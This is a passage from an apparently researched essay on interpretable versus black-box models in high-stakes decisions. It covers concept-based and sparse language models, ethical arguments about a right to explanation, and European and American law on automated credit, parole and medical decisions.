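Guide Labs, an American company, released a larger model of this kind, Steerling-8B, in February 2026. It has 8 billion parameters and passes its calculations through about 33,000 named concepts and about 100,000 more that it learned without names. The company says it performs about 90% as well as existing models. Users can see which concepts contributed to a word and turn some of them up or down. But an ordinary large network still determines how strongly each concept applies, and nobody could check more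 than 100,000 concepts by hand. As with concept bottlenecks for X-rays, a concept could also carry information that its name doesn't suggest.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to simplify the network itself by training small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so that each part connected to only a few others. They could then trace complete mechanisms for simple tasks, such as choosing the right type of quotation mark to close quoted text in a program. These models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and the tasks were much simpler than choosing a treatment.

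### Using a language model to build a small model

An organisation can instead use a language model to prepare the inputs for a small interpretable model, which makes the prediction. Jered McInerney and colleagues tried this with hospital records in 2023. An expert writes questions such as "Does this patient have heart failure?", a language model answers them from the notes, and a linear model uses the answers to predict outcomes such as readmission. Its predictions were about as good as those of linear models that used existing labels for the same features. The language model can still misread a note, but a doctor can compare each answer with the patient's record.

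A language model can also help train a system that then runs without it. In 2023 Chandan Singh, Rich Caruana and colleagues used one to help set a weight for each word or short phrase. Their classifier adds up the weights of the words and phrases in a text. On some tasks it outperformed GPT-J, a 2021 language model with 6 billion parameters, although it was 10,000 times smaller. GPT-J is far weaker than current models, so the comparison doesn't show that adding up phrase weights is enough for hard questions.

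The same strategy works with tables. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) used TabPFN, a black box for tabular data, to find inputs that interact, then added four of these interactions to an explainable boosting machine. They ranked six methods by error on a collection of prediction tasks. TabPFN came first with an average rank of 1.63, the interpretable model had 2.26, and XGBoost, a popular version of boosted trees, had 3.30. The ranks don't show how large the differences in error were, and all the datasets were small. Still, a black box can apparently help an interpretable model predict better without taking part in the final decision.

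### Where the case for interpretable models still applies

Interpretable models already exist for some of the questions people ask language models. A doctor who wants to know a patient's risk of seizures could have a language model find the six features of the 2HELPS2B score in the written EEG report, then calculate the score from its published points. She could check each feature and the addition. If the language model estimated the risk directly, she would lose that check, and the hospital would need good evidence that the estimate was more accurate than the score.

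Rudin's argument that a simple model is sufficient fails for open questions about treatment. A black box may be acceptable there if a doctor can verify the claims in its answer and has time to do so. Forecasts about individuals are harder to verify. A parole board that gets a persuasive paragraph about a prisoner can't consult a guideline to learn whether he will be arrested again, and it can't assume that the paragraph gives the real causes of the forecast. The case for a readable score is much stronger for these forecasts, and courts usually have the tabular data to build one.

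Rudin's objections to misleading explanations and secrecy apply to language models too. A fluent but unfaithful explanation may be harder to question than a chart of feature attributions, because it reads like a colleague's reasoning. A hospital that uses a model on a company's servers can't inspect the model's weights and may not know when the company replaces the model. The hospital's test results for the old version might not hold for the new one.

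## Ethical arguments for and against requiring interpretable models

Even if a court knew exactly how accurate a readable risk score and a black box would be on its own cases, it would still have to decide whether it owes defendants, judges or the public a model they can read. Many arguments for transparency, if they succeed, establish only a weaker duty, such as showing people their data or publishing error rates.

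### Reasons for the person judged

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a model that scored teachers and helped the city decide whom to fire. The formula was complex and secret, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses this case in an argument for a moral right:

1. People have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy" within powerful institutions they can't avoid. This means being able to influence the rules, plan how to meet them and get mistakes corrected.
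2. They can't do these things well without knowing the rules and the reasons for them.
3. Decision-makers can explain the rules and reasons at a tolerable cost.
4. So people have a right to these explanations.

Someone might object to the second premise by arguing that people need only evidence that something went wrong. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several service jobs that involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, needed no further explanation to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family and wouldn't have known what to do with this evidence. Similarly, someone who learns that she was denied a job because of her credit score may not know that the employer was using it to measure trustworthiness,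 or that it is probably a poor measure, and she can't dispute the employer's reason until she knows it.

The third premise is harder to defend. Vredenburgh thinks an organisation can make decisions with a complex model and explain them with simpler rules that approximate it. Experts, like the caseworkers in a welfare office, would help people use the explanations free of charge. But an approximation can mislead the person who needs it. Ana's Shapley values were the same under two lending models, but correcting her missed payment would have got her the loan under only one of them. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* concludes that a right to explanation is feasible only if the models are interpretable.

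That conclusion is too strong for correcting errors, because a lender can fix a record and rerun any model, but it is more convincing for planning. Someone who wants a loan in two years has to compare many possible changes, such as paying off a card or staying longer in a job, and a published score lets her do this at home.

Vredenburgh accepts that explanations of some models will be too inaccurate to use. If such a model imposes serious harms or controls entitlements, the right to explanation prohibits its use when people have no opportunity to understand how to comply. For benefits such as jobs, a vaguer explanation may be enough, provided that all applicants are equally able to use it. The argument therefore supports readable rules most strongly in criminal justice and welfare. Even there, people may not need an explanation of their own case. In Vredenburgh's example, Robodebt, publicity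 about the averaging method helped people challenge their debts without learning why they had received a particular notice.

Cordasco and colleagues deny that self-advocacy can support a general right to explanation. They argue that in open-ended decisions, nobody can state the criteria in advance. For example, a committee choosing a research director may discover what matters only by comparing the candidates. If it had to give each candidate reasons that an outsider could verify, it might count publications instead and make a worse choice. Cordasco and colleagues think that organisations do sometimes owe people detailed explanations, but for reasons of legality, fairness or trust. Their objection has less force for lending or parole, where the outcome to predict is fixed in advance and interpretable models have often predicted it fairly well.

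Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) similarly argue in *No right to an explanation* that a general right to one would often be unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. For example, a prisoner with a wrong entry in his file mainly needs a right to have it corrected. But a right to correction works only if someone has to recalculate the score. Glenn Rodríguez ran into this problem when he couldn't show that the mistake in his COMPAS answers mattered.

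Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base the right on trust and informed consent. They argue that a customer's consent is not complete when she agrees to hand over data, because the company may later use it for something else. A customer who gave a shop her address for deliveries could then reasonably ask why it affected her credit. This argument supports telling people how a company uses their data, but the company could do that without an interpretable model.

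### What officials owe the public

The political philosopher Seth Lazar argues that explanations are also due to the wider community:

1. Power over people is legitimate only if members of the community can tell that those who hold it have proper authority and follow proper procedures.
2. They can't tell this unless the powerful can explain how they make decisions, including how they use software.
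3. So those who govern with software owe the community an explanation of it.

On this view, a parole board would owe the public an explanation even if no prisoner ever asked for one. This view has an advantage over arguments based on individual rights, because some faults can't be seen in a single case. A prisoner who sees only his own score can't tell whether the model treats young people too harshly.

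The explanation Lazar argues for may not need to include a readable formula. The software that chose American patients for extra care predicted their costs, not their illness. Publishing that fact in one sentence might have informed the public better than publishing a list of weights. Lazar's argument therefore supports disclosing a model's purpose and results at least as strongly as it supports interpretability.

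Officials could also let an independent inspector review a secret model on the public's behalf. This might suit a tax office, but the public would have to trust the inspector to examine the model carefully and promptly. The Dutch justice inspectorate reported the errors in OxRec about eight years after they began.

### Readable rules without good reasons

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argued in 2018 that people can understand a rule completely and still have no idea whether it is acceptable:

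1. To judge a rule, people need to know why its developers chose it, as well as what it says.
2. Reading the rule reveals only what it says.
3. So developers should also disclose the reasons for their design, for example by documenting how they chose the data, the inputs and the outcome to predict.

Suppose a lender deducts a point from anyone who applies after midnight, because such applicants have defaulted more often. Applicants could understand this rule, but they couldn't tell whether late applications are a sign of desperation, shift work or nothing. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2026) makes the related point that people who contest a decision need to know its rationale as well as how the system works.

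Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that a good justification can make up for the lack of an explanation. They imagine a simple, transparent rule for allocating donated organs that weighs all the accepted factors properly but also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. People who understood this rule would trust it less. They also describe a black box that predicts when patients will die. Explaining its calculation to a patient wouldn't settle whether the doctor should tell her the result.

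Their argument depends on a distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. They compare a model to a trial judge. An appeal court checks for errors and asks whether the judge's stated reasons are sound, but it doesn't try to discover the judge's private motives. In the same way, they argue, people can trust a reliable model if there is a good ethical justification for how its use distributes benefits and harms, even if nobody understands its calculations.

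The sports car example also shows a weakness in this proposal. People can object to the penalty because they can read the rule. If a black box had learned the same penalty, its developers could have given an excellent justification for the factors they knew about and still missed the penalty. They could have tested for it only if somebody had thought of sports cars. A hospital that can't read its model can still justify the overall pattern of who gets organs, but it may have trouble justifying the result for a particular patient. Selbst and Barocas's argument is therefore best taken as a demand for documentation in addition to transparency.

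### Professionals who answer for the advice

Judges and doctors often know something that isn't in the database, such as unusual details of a crime. Rudin argues that black boxes make this knowledge hard to use:

1. In high-stakes decisions, a professional often has to combine a model's estimate with facts outside the data.
2. To do this properly, she needs to know which facts the model has already counted and how much they matter.
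3. A black box doesn't show her this.
4. So black boxes are often unsuitable for such decisions.

Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, whose estimate of the risk of rearrest doesn't depend on how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to consider the crime themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the score leaves it out. Similarly, a parole board that learns a prisoner has a job waiting for him needs to know whether his risk score already includes employment. Otherwise, the board might count the job twice by lowering his risk again, or leave out something relevant by ignoring it.

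The company could solve part of this problem by publishing a list of inputs, even for a black box. The board would then know whether the score includes employment, but not how much employment affects this prisoner's score. A readable score would show the points for employment, but not how much to adjust for a fact it leaves out, so the board would still have to rely on judgement or other research. The apartment experiments are another reason for caution, since people who could read the formula were no better at correcting its obvious mistake about bathrooms.

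A related argument is that doctors can't be responsible for advice they don't understand. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reply that doctors already use machines such as MRI scanners without fully understanding how they work. They remain responsible because they understand and control the machines well enough for the purpose. This is a good answer to the claim that responsibility requires full understanding. But a radiologist can look at an MRI image and judge for herself whether it shows a tumour. If a black box gives her only a risk of 30%, she has nothing comparable to look at. She can fairly be held responsible for deciding to use the system and for what she did next, but hardly for the number it gave her.

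An approximate explanation might give people something to examine. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that such explanations can improve doctors' working understanding of a black box, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. The experiments only partly support the claim about accuracy, because explanations often did harm when the AI was wrong. Doctors also can't really justify a treatment by citing an inaccurate explanation.

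### Secrecy and the cost of mistakes

Rudin's argument about companies is economic as well as moral:

1. A company can profit from a model by keeping it secret and charging for each use.
2. When the model is wrong, other people bear most of the cost.
3. Secrecy makes it hard for them to find mistakes or show that a simpler model would do as well.
4. So the company has too little reason to make its model careful, simple and easy to use, and governments should intervene.

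A prisoner might serve extra years because of a typing error in a long questionnaire, while the company that designed the questionnaire loses nothing. Rudin compares such companies to the agencies that rated mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies also have no obvious way to make money from a three-line rule list that anyone can copy, so the market may favour complicated products even when they predict no better.

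Instead of requiring interpretable models, governments could make companies pay for the harm their models cause. This would improve the companies' incentives, but a prisoner seeking compensation would first have to prove that the model had made a mistake, which is difficult if its formula is secret. Some disclosure therefore seems necessary under either approach, though the disclosed model need not be simple, because outsiders could also test a published black box.

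Rudin's proposed ban on black boxes that have an equally accurate interpretable alternative would go further. Companies that sold such a black box might even be guilty of a kind of false advertising. Defenders of secrecy object on grounds of intellectual property:

1. Companies invest in useful models because they expect to profit from them.
2. Competitors could copy a readable public model immediately.
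3. So requiring such models would leave society with fewer useful ones.

Rudin suggests paying the developer a lump sum and then releasing the model to everyone. Universities and charities might also build models, as academics and hospitals did with the 2HELPS2B seizure score. This could work well for scores built from existing records. It is less promising when a company must spend heavily to collect new data, and Rudin admits that an overly broad ban could discourage companies from useful work. A government could reduce that risk by limiting the ban to a few uses, such as predicting rearrest, where researchers have already built good readable models.

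The other common defence of secrecy is that people would game a public rule:

1. People who know a rule can change their scores without changing what the rule is supposed to measure.
2. This makes the rule less accurate.
3. So organisations should keep important rules secret.

Rudin replies that a rule open to gaming is probably badly designed. If a credit score measures creditworthiness properly, the things people do to raise it should make them more likely to repay. Vredenburgh adds that organisations can tell people what causes good outcomes instead of listing the signs used to detect them. For example, a ranking might use universities' sports facilities as a sign of student welfare. A university that knew only this sign might build a gym and leave its students no better off, while one that knew what improves welfare could work on that.

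The risk that people will game a transparent model depends on its inputs. People cannot change their age, and a borrower who pays off her debts has reduced her risk of default. But a tax office may treat round expense claims as a sign of hidden income, and someone who learned this could claim $4,987 instead of $5,000 and continue to cheat. Secrecy is therefore easier to defend for this kind of fraud detection than for parole or lending decisions.

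### Tested accuracy instead of understanding

London's version of reliabilism starts from ordinary medical practice:

1. Doctors justifiably use treatments that work in trials, even if nobody knows how they work.
2. A model's advice should meet the same standard of evidence.
3. Preferring a less accurate model because it is readable would expose patients to avoidable harm.
4. So hospitals should choose models by their tested performance, and not require them to be interpretable.

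Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, believing this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. London worries that an interpretable model could encourage the same mistake, because people may treat a plausible association as a cause.

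London also argues that the pneumonia model was right about who was likely to survive with the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who could safely go without that care. London would therefore approve each model only for the decisions on which researchers have tested it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

This rule would have protected the patients with asthma only if someone had noticed that the two questions were different. The researchers noticed this by reading a model. London's approach needs a way to find out that a test is missing before the model harms patients.

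Grote objects to comparing models with drugs. If a drug trial includes the relevant groups of patients, its results often hold elsewhere, although philosophers disagree about how far. But a model can fail in another hospital in the same city. Grote cites a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during its development but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. A good average result may also be weak evidence that the model is right about a particular patient.

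This is a strong objection to relying on one trial but a weaker argument for interpretability, because poor lighting could also make an interpretable model fail. London recommends testing models on data from varied settings and monitoring them in use, which would catch many such failures. Interpretability helps when it lets local staff anticipate a problem. For example, a doctor who knew that a sepsis model used antibiotic orders could warn that it would behave differently in a hospital that prescribes antibiotics earlier.

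Durán and Jongsma give another reason for not relying on transparency. They have in mind a second algorithm that explains the first:

1. An explanation of a black box justifies trust only if people have reason to trust the explaining algorithm.
2. The explaining algorithm is itself opaque.
3. So the explanation moves the problem to another algorithm without solving it.

The argument works fairly well against LIME or SHAP, and Rudin would agree with much of it. It doesn't apply to a five-line scoring rule, which needs no second algorithm to explain it. Durán and Jongsma suggest that insisting on interpretable models might defeat the purpose of using AI, but that is true only if interpretable models predict much worse than opaque ones.

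Under computational reliabilism, an alternative to requiring transparency, a doctor may believe a model's result if validation, robustness checks, past use and expert judgement indicate that the model usually produces trustworthy results. On this view, transparency could be further evidence, but it would not be sufficient alone.

Grote finds this standard too vague, because it sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't explain how to apply each kind of evidence to medical models. Before outsiders tested Epic's first sepsis model, for example, a buyer might reasonably have thought that the company's results and years of use in hospitals met the standard, although a long history of use is good evidence only if someone has been recording the failures.

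Doboszewski and Elder (2026) offer a more precise condition in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*. They argue that astronomers can trust opaque machine learning when other methods independently check its results, and that there is then little need to make it interpretable. Some medical models meet this condition, since a biopsy can show whether a scan was read correctly. Parole models often don't, because if a board keeps a prisoner locked up over a high risk score, nobody can find out whether he would have reoffended. Reliabilism is much less reassuring when the decision itself prevents anyone from discovering a mistake.

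Durán and Jongsma also deny that trusting a result is enough to justify acting on it. If a reliable model warns that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection, one doctor might give antibiotics immediately, while another might wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both could say they were putting safety first. Patients' values matter too, since one may want to live as long as possible and another to suffer as little as possible. Durán and Jongsma point out that a system that recommends only the treatment with the longest survival would restrict patients' choices even if everyone understood it. They add that a black box could avoid this by listing several suitable treatments.

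### The charge of a double standard

Human reasoning is opaque too, and John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that this makes special demands on AI hard to justify:

1. People accept decisions from judges and doctors whose thought processes nobody can inspect, provided that they can give reasons afterwards.
2. Nothing about AI justifies a stricter standard.
3. So AI systems need to provide only the kind of reasons that people provide.

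According to Grote, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that technical systems go wrong because people design them poorly. To prevent these failures, someone must be able to examine the technical details. No one can inspect and repair a judge in the same way. This justifies a stricter standard of transparency for technical systems, whose details should be open to the engineers and auditors who can use them, though not necessarily to every patient or defendant.

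A faulty risk score can affect defendants in several states, while a biased judge affects only the people in one courtroom. Governments can often choose a score whose reasoning can be inspected, which they can't do with a judge, so requiring an interpretable score is often feasible.

Vredenburgh's argument suggests another response, which is to hold humans and algorithms to the same demanding standard. Vredenburgh thinks that bureaucracies can be as opaque as algorithms and that people have a right to explanations from both. An official who refuses a benefit without giving the rule and the reason for it has also done something wrong. The opacity of human decisions is then a reason to improve them and does not justify using black boxes.

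### The life-saving black box

Rudin and Radin describe a vote at a machine learning conference in 2018. The audience had to imagine needing cancer surgery and choose between two surgeons. A human surgeon could explain everything but had a 15% chance of causing the patient's death. A robot had only a 2% chance of failure but could explain nothing. All but one of those who voted chose the robot. The vote suggests an argument:

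1. A black box could save more lives than any alternative.
2. It would be wrong to let people die in order to have an explanation.
3. So it would be wrong to ban the black box.

Rudin and Radin call the choice between an explanation and a lower risk a false one, because nobody asked whether the robot had to be a black box. If someone can build an interpretable robot that is just as safe, patients can have both.

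This reply challenges only the first premise of the argument. If no interpretable robot could match the black box, most people would have good reason to choose the black box, and Rudin's proposed ban would allow it. The disagreement is over how often no interpretable model can match the black box, and who has to prove it. Rudin would require the seller of a black box to look first for an interpretable model that performs as well. That seems fair when the seller has data that the patient lacks.

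The example also assumes that everyone knows the true failure rates. A network that Rudin describes relied on the word "portable", which indicated the type of X-ray machine, much as the Covid-19 models relied on text printed on X-rays. A patient offered a robot with a 2% failure rate should therefore ask where surgeons have tested it.

The hardest cases are those in which the black box is slightly more accurate. Rudin's ban doesn't apply to them, so a transplant organisation can't use it to decide whether to give up 1.3 percentage points of accuracy for rules that doctors can check.

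### Strong and moderate interpretability

Grote distinguishes two kinds of interpretability by design. Strong interpretability means using a simple model, such as a regression or a decision tree. Moderate interpretability means combining deep learning with parts people can understand. Grote doubts a strongly interpretable model could replace a deep network that reads scans extremely well, but thinks a moderately interpretable one might.

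One of Grote's examples is BagNet, an image classifier that uses a neural network to assess small patches of a picture and then combines the results in a simple linear step. A user can see a map of how much each patch contributed, and the map is faithful because it comes from the calculation itself. BagNet came close to the best deep networks of its time on the ImageNet benchmark. Another example, Barnett and colleagues' network for mammograms, had an AUC of about 0.84, compared with 0.91 for the radiologists. Grote notes that it was unclear how an unrestricted network would have done, so it is unknown how much performance, if any, the network lost by being interpretable.

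Grote's argument for accepting some loss of accuracy runs as follows:

1. A model that does extremely well in some conditions may fail badly in others.
2. People can understand an interpretable model better, and its performance is likely to be more stable.
3. In medicine, avoiding serious failures matters more than getting the best result in ideal conditions.
4. So hospitals should generally prefer the interpretable model, even if it scores somewhat lower on a benchmark.

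The second premise needs evidence for each model, and stability isn't enough by itself. In Lukas's intensive care data, the more stable model was consistently less accurate. Grote recognises that better black boxes could overturn the case for interpretable models, and that the choice may ultimately depend on values.

Grote also admits that the boundary between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations is blurred. Developers can build a map of important regions into the last layers of a network or add one afterwards, and it isn't obvious that the built-in map will always be more faithful. A buyer of a moderately interpretable model therefore has to ask which parts of the calculation people can follow. A hospital that needs to check every step, for example because a patient may challenge the result, would still need a strongly interpretable model.

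The table shows how each argument depends on the difference in accuracy between an interpretable model and the best black box.

| Argument | Does it need the interpretable model to be as accurate? | If the interpretable model is less accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-advocacy (Vredenburgh) | Only in part | The right still excludes opaque models for serious harms and entitlements, but is more flexible about benefits |
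| Public justification (Lazar) | No | Officials still owe the public an explanation |
| Reasons for the design (Selbst and Barocas) | No | Developers can document any type of model |
| Facts outside the data (Rudin) | Only in part | The black box may be better overall if its lead outweighs what professionals can add |
| Cost of mistakes (Rudin) | No for disclosure, yes for the proposed ban | Companies should still allow outside checks, but may sell the black box |
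| Intellectual property and gaming | No | Both objections concern publication, whatever the model's accuracy |
| Comparison with drugs (London) | No, it needs a gap | Choosing the interpretable model harms patients; with no gap, there is no such harm |
| Computational reliabilism (Durán and Jongsma) | No | Doctors may trust either model if the evidence for it is good |
| Double standard (Zerilli and colleagues) | No | AI and people should still meet the same standard |
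| Life-saving black box | No, it needs a gap | The larger the gap, the stronger the case for the black box |
| False choice (Rudin) | Yes | The reply fails for that task |
| Stability before peak accuracy (Grote) | No | Hospitals should accept a modest loss if the interpretable model is more stable |

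## What the law requires

European and American law mostly requires organisations to explain their decisions and leaves them free to choose the model. The rules differ in who gets the explanation, how much it must reveal and whether they still apply when a person makes the final decision. A post-hoc explanation of a black-box model would probably satisfy several of these rules.

### Automated decisions under European data protection law

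Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

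Lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. As Górski notes, the regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not binding by itself. In 2017 Sandra Wachter and colleagues argued that people had a right only to general information about how a system worked, not to the reasons for their own result. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if people can use it to exercise their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

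The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), first had to settle whether these rights apply when one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. A lender had refused a loan to a German woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete some allegedly wrong entries. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the decisions, so Article 22 seemed not to apply to SCHUFA.

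The CJEU (2023) rejected that argument. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If calculating the score didn't count as a decision, nobody would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA could say that it hadn't made the decision and the lender usually wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

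This matters for decision support because an organisation can't avoid the GDPR's rules just by having another company's employee sign the refusal. The ruling is about credit agencies, but its reasoning might also apply to a firm that sells risk scores to landlords or employers. The law is less clear when staff overrule a score fairly often. A bank that rejects one recommendation in five probably doesn't draw on the score as strongly as the banks in OQ's case did, and its applicants may need to rely on another law to get an explanation.

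### What counts as an explanation

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what the right entitles people to. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". Yet the score it gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

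In 2019 an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law. The company provided nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the company had already done enough. CK went to court again. A court-appointed expert thought she should get her data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check these, the expert also wanted the company to give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year.

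The CJEU held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so Dun & Bradstreet couldn't meet its duty just by sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. Nor could it refuse because the calculation was too complicated to explain. The CJEU also said that the company would have to explain any difference the Austrian court confirmed between its actual assessment and the result it had given her.

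The judgment gives some support to counterfactual explanations. The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Suppose the company reran its model and found that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. That would be true of the model no matter how complicated it was. But telling her this might not be enough by itself, because the court also said that CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the company used them.

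The court didn't discuss LIME or SHAP. A company should be cautious about using either because of the words "actually applied", since LIME approximates the model with a different formula and Shapley values can be the same for two models with different rules. A company that relied on such a method would need evidence that the explanation described its own model correctly. The judgment doesn't require an interpretable model. Publishing one could serve as a clear explanation if it were a five-line scoring rule, but not if it were a formula with hundreds of weights.

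The CJEU said that CK's right to an explanation is meant to let people give their view and contest the decision. But Freiesleben and colleagues proved that a counterfactual explanation can be completely accurate and still provide little evidence of a mistake. CK's separate right to see her personal data may be more useful for proving a decision wrong, because it lets her look for wrong entries.

The court also rejected an Austrian rule that usually denied people access when access would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to keep something secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. This is a sensible compromise, but it depends on a judge or official who can understand the model. It can also be slow. The European judgment came more than five years after CK won her case in Austria.

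### New rights for European borrowers

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, gives borrowers rights that cover more cases. Under Article 18(8), these rights apply whenever a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess someone's ability to repay, even if a loan officer makes the decision. The borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review the decision.

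This closes much of the gap left by the GDPR. A bank that rejects one recommendation in five would still have to explain its assessment to borrowers who ask. Górski objects that the content of the right remains vague. "Logic" could mean the general weight of each factor across all applicants or the reasons for one result. For example, income might carry half the weight in general, while one applicant is refused mainly because of her credit history. The general weights would then mislead her about her own case. Before the CJEU ruled in CK's case, a Dutch appeal court and an Austrian federal court had accepted general weights under the GDPR.

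A counterfactual or an accurate list of the main factors could probably satisfy Article 18(8). But the lender must also have someone who can review the assessment, and that person needs to understand more than the list shows. An employee who sees only that debts contributed 40% to a refusal can hardly judge whether the refusal was right. An interpretable model would make the review easier, since the employee could correct an entry, add up the points again and check whether anything relevant was missing.

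### The AI Act and its delayed dates

The EU's AI Act regulates systems it classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and law enforcement. Articles 13 and 14 protect the organisations and staff who use these systems, and only indirectly protect the people being judged. Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much and reject its output.

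Neither article requires an interpretable model. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools, so a developer could argue that a black box with good explanation software complies. Such software is a weak safeguard, because clinicians in the overreliance experiments still followed biased advice too often when they saw explanations of this kind. To show that oversight worked, a developer would need to test whether staff caught the system's mistakes.

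Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, people can ask for an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even when an official makes the decision. But a truthful explanation could leave out how the model calculated its output. For example, a benefits office might tell a claimant that a score led it to open her file and that an official then stopped her payments because of undeclared income. That would cover the system's role and the main element of the decision, but she wouldn't know why her score was high.

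Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law gives the same right. Górski concludes that it doesn't cover credit scoring, because Article 18(8) already gives borrowers that right. Article 86 excludes systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. A patient whose doctor used an AI system to read a scan would therefore usually have to rely on other laws.

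The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore postponed Articles 13 and 14. According to the National Law Review, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classified as high-risk by their use, including those for credit assessment. For AI in products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

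It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, postpones only parts of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it seems to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is among those postponed. Someone who asked for an explanation today might be told that, legally, no system of this kind is high-risk yet.

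Many older systems will stay exempt for longer because, under the European Union's amendment, the Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. Developers can sell further copies of the same model without meeting the new requirements. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A private company that is unsure whether its black-box system would comply therefore has a reason to put it on sale before December 2027 and then avoid significant design changes, even if a better design becomes available.

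### American rules on credit

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a refused applicant is entitled to a statement of the specific, principal reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The duty applies whether a person, a formula or both made the decision, so no one has to decide whether the process was fully automated.

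The official commentary on Regulation B describes ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Missed payments | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Years in current job | 12 | 10 | none |

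In this invented example, the lender would give debts as the main reason, followed by missed payments. The method is easy to apply to a scoring system because every factor has its own points. A black-box model with interactions between factors doesn't assign points to each one, so a lender might use Shapley values or another feature attribution method instead.

In a 2022 circular, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added that post-hoc explanations are approximations whose accuracy lenders must be able to check, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. This comes close to Rudin's objection. The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it applies whether or not the bureau keeps the circular.

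Even an accurate notice can leave out what an applicant most needs to know. The commentary doesn't require lenders to explain how a factor counted against someone. Ana therefore couldn't learn from the notice, or from Shapley values, whether correcting the missed payment would get her the loan.

### American rules on medicine

A 2016 US law exempts some clinical decision support software from medical device regulation if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept that condition in its 2026 guidance. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for this exemption, even if a professional can review the basis for its output.

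A scoring system for seizures could meet the condition fairly easily, because a doctor can check each finding and add up the points. A list of Shapley values is less likely to meet it. The list might show her that creatinine contributed 15% to a warning of kidney failure, but not whether the warning was medically sound. A citation to a guideline, with the relevant passage and the patient's test results, would give her more to review.

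Software that fails the test is still legal, but its developer may have to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective. Either the doctor can check the basis of the advice or a regulator examines the evidence that the product works, a choice that resembles the dispute between Rudin and London. The law is weakest when software claims the exemption because it displays reasons, but busy doctors don't check them.

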